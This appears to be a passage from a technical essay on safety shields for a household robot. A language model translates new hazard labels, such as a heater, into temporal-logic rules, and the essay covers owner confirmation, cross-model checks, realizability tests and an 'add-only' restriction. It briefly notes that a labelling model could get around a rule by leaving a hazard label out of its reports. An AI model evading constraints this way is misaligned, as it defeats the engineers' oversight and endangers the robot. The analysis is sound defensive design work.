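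An owner can judge a rule's effect on the robot more easily than its wording. The program has both the old shield and the new one, so it can list the moves that only the new one would block. For a correct heater label, the message would be "I will stay in the hall and the doorway while the heater is in the kitchen. Is that right?" If the label were on the umbrella stand by mistake, the message would be "I will stay out of the hall", and most people would object. This check catches errors in the name, and errors in the rule or the scope that change the robot's movements today. It doesn't catch a detector that will miss the heater next week. The owner also takes a few seconds to answer, and a robot near the ramp may pass the point of no return in that time, so the shield should block the ramp until the answer comes.

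A second model can check the formula when nobody is at home. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) criticises translators that rely on one language model, because nothing outside the model then corrects the biases and blind spots from its training. An engineer could have two different models translate the label and let a program compare the resulting automata. If they differ, the program can produce a run that one accepts and the other rejects, such as the robot touching the heater once and then leaving. Anyone could then settle the difference by answering "May I touch it briefly?" The comparison would miss an error that both models make, such as mistaking the heater for a loudspeaker.

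### Checking the rule against the old ones

A program can test whether a new rule contradicts the rules in force. Yang and colleagues ran three tests in which the constraints made the task impossible. Their system detected the conflict and stopped without entering an unsafe state. Two planners that received the rules only as text tried to finish the task and broke the rules.

The useful test for a shield is whether the joint specification is realizable from the robot's current state, which synthesis checks anyway. Checking only that some run satisfies all the rules is not enough, because a robot on the ramp may have no such run left.

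This check finds only rules that are too strict. A rule that is too weak leaves the robot more freedom, so it never causes a conflict. The label on the umbrella stand passes the check from the doorway, and so does a rule whose proposition is never true. An engineer can also test for rules that have no effect. If the shield permits the same moves before and after the extension, either the old rules already covered the hazard or the new symbol has no working detector. With the heater on the kitchen floor, the number of moves the shield permits inside its winning region should drop from seven to three.

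### Letting a model add rules but never remove them

Engineers can also let a language model add rules to the specification but not delete or rewrite existing ones. If the original rule is φ and the model adds ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on, the specification becomes φ ∧ ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ ∧ …. Every run that satisfies this specification also satisfies φ, even if the added rules are wrong. If φ keeps the robot off the stairs, a hallucinated hazard cannot let it onto them, provided that the other conditions for preserving old guarantees hold. LogicGuard and RoboGuard don't have this property, since LogicGuard deletes rules and RoboGuard writes a new set of rules for each map.

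The same argument shows where the restriction fails. Each addition can only shrink the set of acceptable runs, and the set can become empty. This happens with the mistaken label on the umbrella stand. The winning region is the doorway, the ramp and the kitchen floor, so the shield sends a robot in the doorway down to the kitchen. The owner sees it beside the heater and says "No, that one!" The model adds the kitchen floor to the places where *heater* is true, but it may not withdraw the label from the hall. The doorway and the ramp are now the only places where the robot breaks no rule. The ramp drops out of the winning region because both its exits are forbidden, and the doorway then drops out because its exits are the ramp and the hall. No shield exists, and every action the robot can take on the kitchen floor breaks a rule.

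The system could refuse any addition that makes the specification unrealizable. The current shield would then remain nonblocking, but when two labels conflict, the earlier one would take precedence. Here the false label came first, so the system would refuse the true one and leave the robot parked at the heater. The system can avoid this by ranking rules from the engineers first, then labels that a person has confirmed, then labels from a model alone, and removing the lowest-ranked one when there is a conflict. Rodríguez and Sánchez point to research on maximum realizability, which looks for a useful shield when no shield can enforce the full specification. In either case, something has to be able to remove a rule, and it should not be the model that added it.

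An "only add" rule has to restrict more than the deletion of formulas, because adding some formulas also weakens the shield. In the method of Boteanu and colleagues, the answers add assumptions about the environment, and each one releases the robot from its duties in more situations. The restriction therefore has to apply to the robot's side of the specification, and also to the labelling function. A model that is not allowed to delete "always not *heater*" can still get around that rule by reporting only {*kitchen*} when the heater is there. A model that supplies labels should therefore be able to add *heater* to a place by itself, but should need a person or a separate sensor to remove it.

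### The guarantee that remains

What the synthesis program proves is a statement about labels. Let ψ be the hazard rule, and call a run harmful if the heater damages the robot or something it carries. The proof shows that the labels of every run under the shield satisfy ψ. To conclude that no such run is harmful, one more condition has to hold:

- Every harmful run has labels that violate ψ.

Safety requires every harmful run to have labels that violate ψ. For "always not *heater*", the labelling function must return a set containing *heater* whenever the robot or its load is close enough to a hot heater to be damaged. This condition fails if the symbol is attached to an umbrella stand instead, if the detector misses a heater under a towel, if the rule allows a short touch that is enough to melt a bumper, or if the scope leaves out a laundry basket the robot is carrying. Safety doesn't require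 the converse, that every run with labels that violate ψ is harmful, but the robot is less useful when the shield blocks harmless runs.

The full guarantee then reads as follows. The robot stays off the stairs and comes to no harm at the heater, whatever its planner chooses, if:

1. every harmful run has labels that violate the hazard rule;
2. the old propositions keep their meaning;
3. the abstraction allows for every move the real system can make, and people and pets behave as the specification assumes;
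4. the robot is in the new winning region at the handover.

If only the first condition fails, a bad label can lead to damaged bumpers or unfinished errands, but the older proof that the robot stays off the stairs still holds. The first condition is also the only one that nobody can check against a formula or a floor plan. An engineer can estimate how often it holds by testing the detector on pictures of the heater, and the guarantee is then no better than that estimate. With the detector that misses one look in fifty, the robot touches the heater on about one in every fifty trips to the kitchen, rather than never.
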